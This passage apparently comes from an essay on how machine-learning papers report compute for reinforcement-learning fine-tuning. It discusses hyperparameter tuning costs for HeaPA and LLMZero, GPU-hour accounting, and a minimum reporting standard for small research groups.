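The biggest gap is tuning. HeaPA sorts its prompts into two groups by difficulty, and Wang and colleagues also tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. On the first dataset, the average of the seven benchmark scores was 51.1% with two groups, 47.0% with five and 35.2% with 15. The averages printed for more than two groups are about four points lower than the averages calculated from the listed scores. Plain GRPO scored 46.5%, so a poor choice of this setting can make HeaPA perform worse than GRPO. A developer who had to try all five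 values to find the best one would need five runs.

### How tuning runs enter the GPU-hours

Few papers report how much compute tuning takes, but *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the GPU-hours of every run, including those that crashed. Its system, LLMZero, uses a language model to tune GRPO during training. The model reads the training curves, stops runs that look hopeless, and restarts from earlier checkpoints with new settings. The whole search took between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours on each of the four tasks, 11 to 31 times as many as the first run with default settings.

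The figures for SSMR-Bench, a set of music-theory questions, depend heavily on which resources are counted toward the result. The policy has 4 billion parameters, and a program checks the answers. Random search consisted of eight complete runs with randomly chosen settings.

| GPU-hours | Runs behind the final model | All runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 291 | 291 | 65.8% |
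| Random search | 280 | 6,830 | 74.4% |
| LLMZero | 1,766 | 4,159 | 82.2% |

LLMZero uses 39% fewer GPU-hours than random search when all runs are counted, but six times as many when only the runs behind the final model are counted. The best random run was the shortest of the eight, so a paper reporting it alone would understate random search's GPU-hours by a factor of 24. Developers at Amazon had also tuned the default settings on other tasks, and the hours that took are not reported anywhere.

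The formula in *Show Your Work* estimates the best score to expect from a given number of runs, which is a fairer measure of random search than its single best run. On ChemCoTBench, a chemistry task, one random run took 568 GPU-hours on average and had an expected validation score of 28.9%. The expected best score rose to 30.6% with four runs and to 31.3% with eight runs, or 4,543 GPU-hours. LLMZero reached 33.2% after 1,211 GPU-hours.

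A developer can divide the compute used in a search among all the training runs that reuse its settings, as with the teacher in distillation. Fang and colleagues tested such reuse by applying the schedule found on SSMR-Bench to the other three tasks. On two of them, it did about as well as a schedule from a fresh search. On the third, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 36.2%, while the default settings scored 39.0%. Dividing the compute this way is therefore reasonable only if someone has checked that the settings also work for the later runs.

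The comparison of LLMZero with a second tuning system, a general-purpose agent that plans its own experiments, illustrates two more of the requirements. The abstract describes the budgets as matched, but they match only in the number of training rounds. The agent used at most 709 GPU-hours on any task, a fraction of LLMZero's total. On SSMR-Bench, the agent passed 82% validation accuracy after 329 GPU-hours, far sooner than LLMZero, which needed 1,912. LLMZero reached 86% after 2,379 GPU-hours. The agent stopped at 84.6% after 600, although the 1.4-point shortfall is within the noise of a 500-question test.

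### Objections

The most obvious complaint is the added compute, which comes mainly from extra seeds and longer baselines. Most of the resource table comes from logs that the training software already keeps, and the *Show Your Work* curve reuses finished runs. Three seeds for each of two methods means six runs instead of two, which is prohibitive for the largest models. Researchers can repeat only the central comparison, as Wang and colleagues did, or repeat it on a smaller model. They can also choose the number of seeds based on the size of the claimed advantage. With the spread in the invented example and three seeds per method, the 95% range excludes equality only if the ratio is above about 1.7. Three seeds would therefore be enough to show a tenfold advantage, but a 10% advantage would need far more seeds than most groups can run.

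Hardware figures also go out of date. AlgoPerf had to recalibrate its time limits when it moved from V100 to A100 GPUs. Software affects results too, since versions of the same algorithm in two programming frameworks reached the target on different sets of tasks. Papers should therefore report GPU-hours alongside tokens and FLOPs, which future readers can still use. The hours are still needed because FLOPs alone would hide the whole benefit of asynchronous training.

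Some companies already disclose some of this information. Alibaba published the GPU-hours for Qwen3's reinforcement learning and distillation, and the LLMZero team did its work at Amazon. A company that wants to hide the size of its runs can set the baseline to 1 in every row and publish only ratios, which still show whether a method saves time by using more samples. Other companies will publish a single favourable number regardless of the standard, and readers should then accept the claim only for the unit reported.

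I think the strongest objection is that many users have only one scarce resource. A group with a fixed number of paid annotators and GPUs to spare cares about labels. That group needs only one row of the table, and a paper written for it can simply claim that its method needs fewer labels. But a researcher who publishes a general method doesn't know which resource readers lack. With the full table, each reader can multiply the amounts by local prices and add them up.

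The comparison between LLMZero and the general-purpose agent shows how much prices can matter. Over the four tasks, language model fees were $48 for LLMZero and $3,545 for the agent, a 73-fold difference that the paper emphasises. But LLMZero used about 25,700 more GPU-hours, so it is cheaper overall only if an A100 costs less than 14 cents an hour, far below normal rental prices. A reader who saw only the fees would wrongly conclude that LLMZero was cheaper. Its final scores were 2 to 3.5 points higher, which may justify the extra expense.

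### A minimum version for small groups

A group with a few GPUs and one or two weeks can't meet all seven requirements. It can still record four numbers for every run, including failed ones: optimizer steps, responses generated, tokens processed and GPU-hours, with the type of GPU. It should give the baseline as many tuning runs as the new method and train both for the same number of GPU-hours. It can then use the learning curves to report how much compute each method needed to reach each of two targets. It should also state in one sentence what the totals exclude. With only one seed per method, the group should publish the measurements but avoid a headline ratio.

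The result fits into a short paragraph. An invented example might read:

> On eight A100s, method A first reached a 55% win rate after 30 GPU-hours and RLOO after 42. Method A first reached 60% after 70 GPU-hours and RLOO after 75. Method A generated 1.6 times as many responses as RLOO to reach each target. Each method had four tuning runs and one final seed. The totals exclude tuning and the training of the shared reward model.

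A reader could conclude from this that method A probably saves GPU time at the lower target, but that the difference at the higher target is too small to rank the methods on one seed. They could also conclude that RLOO is the better choice if scoring responses is expensive.
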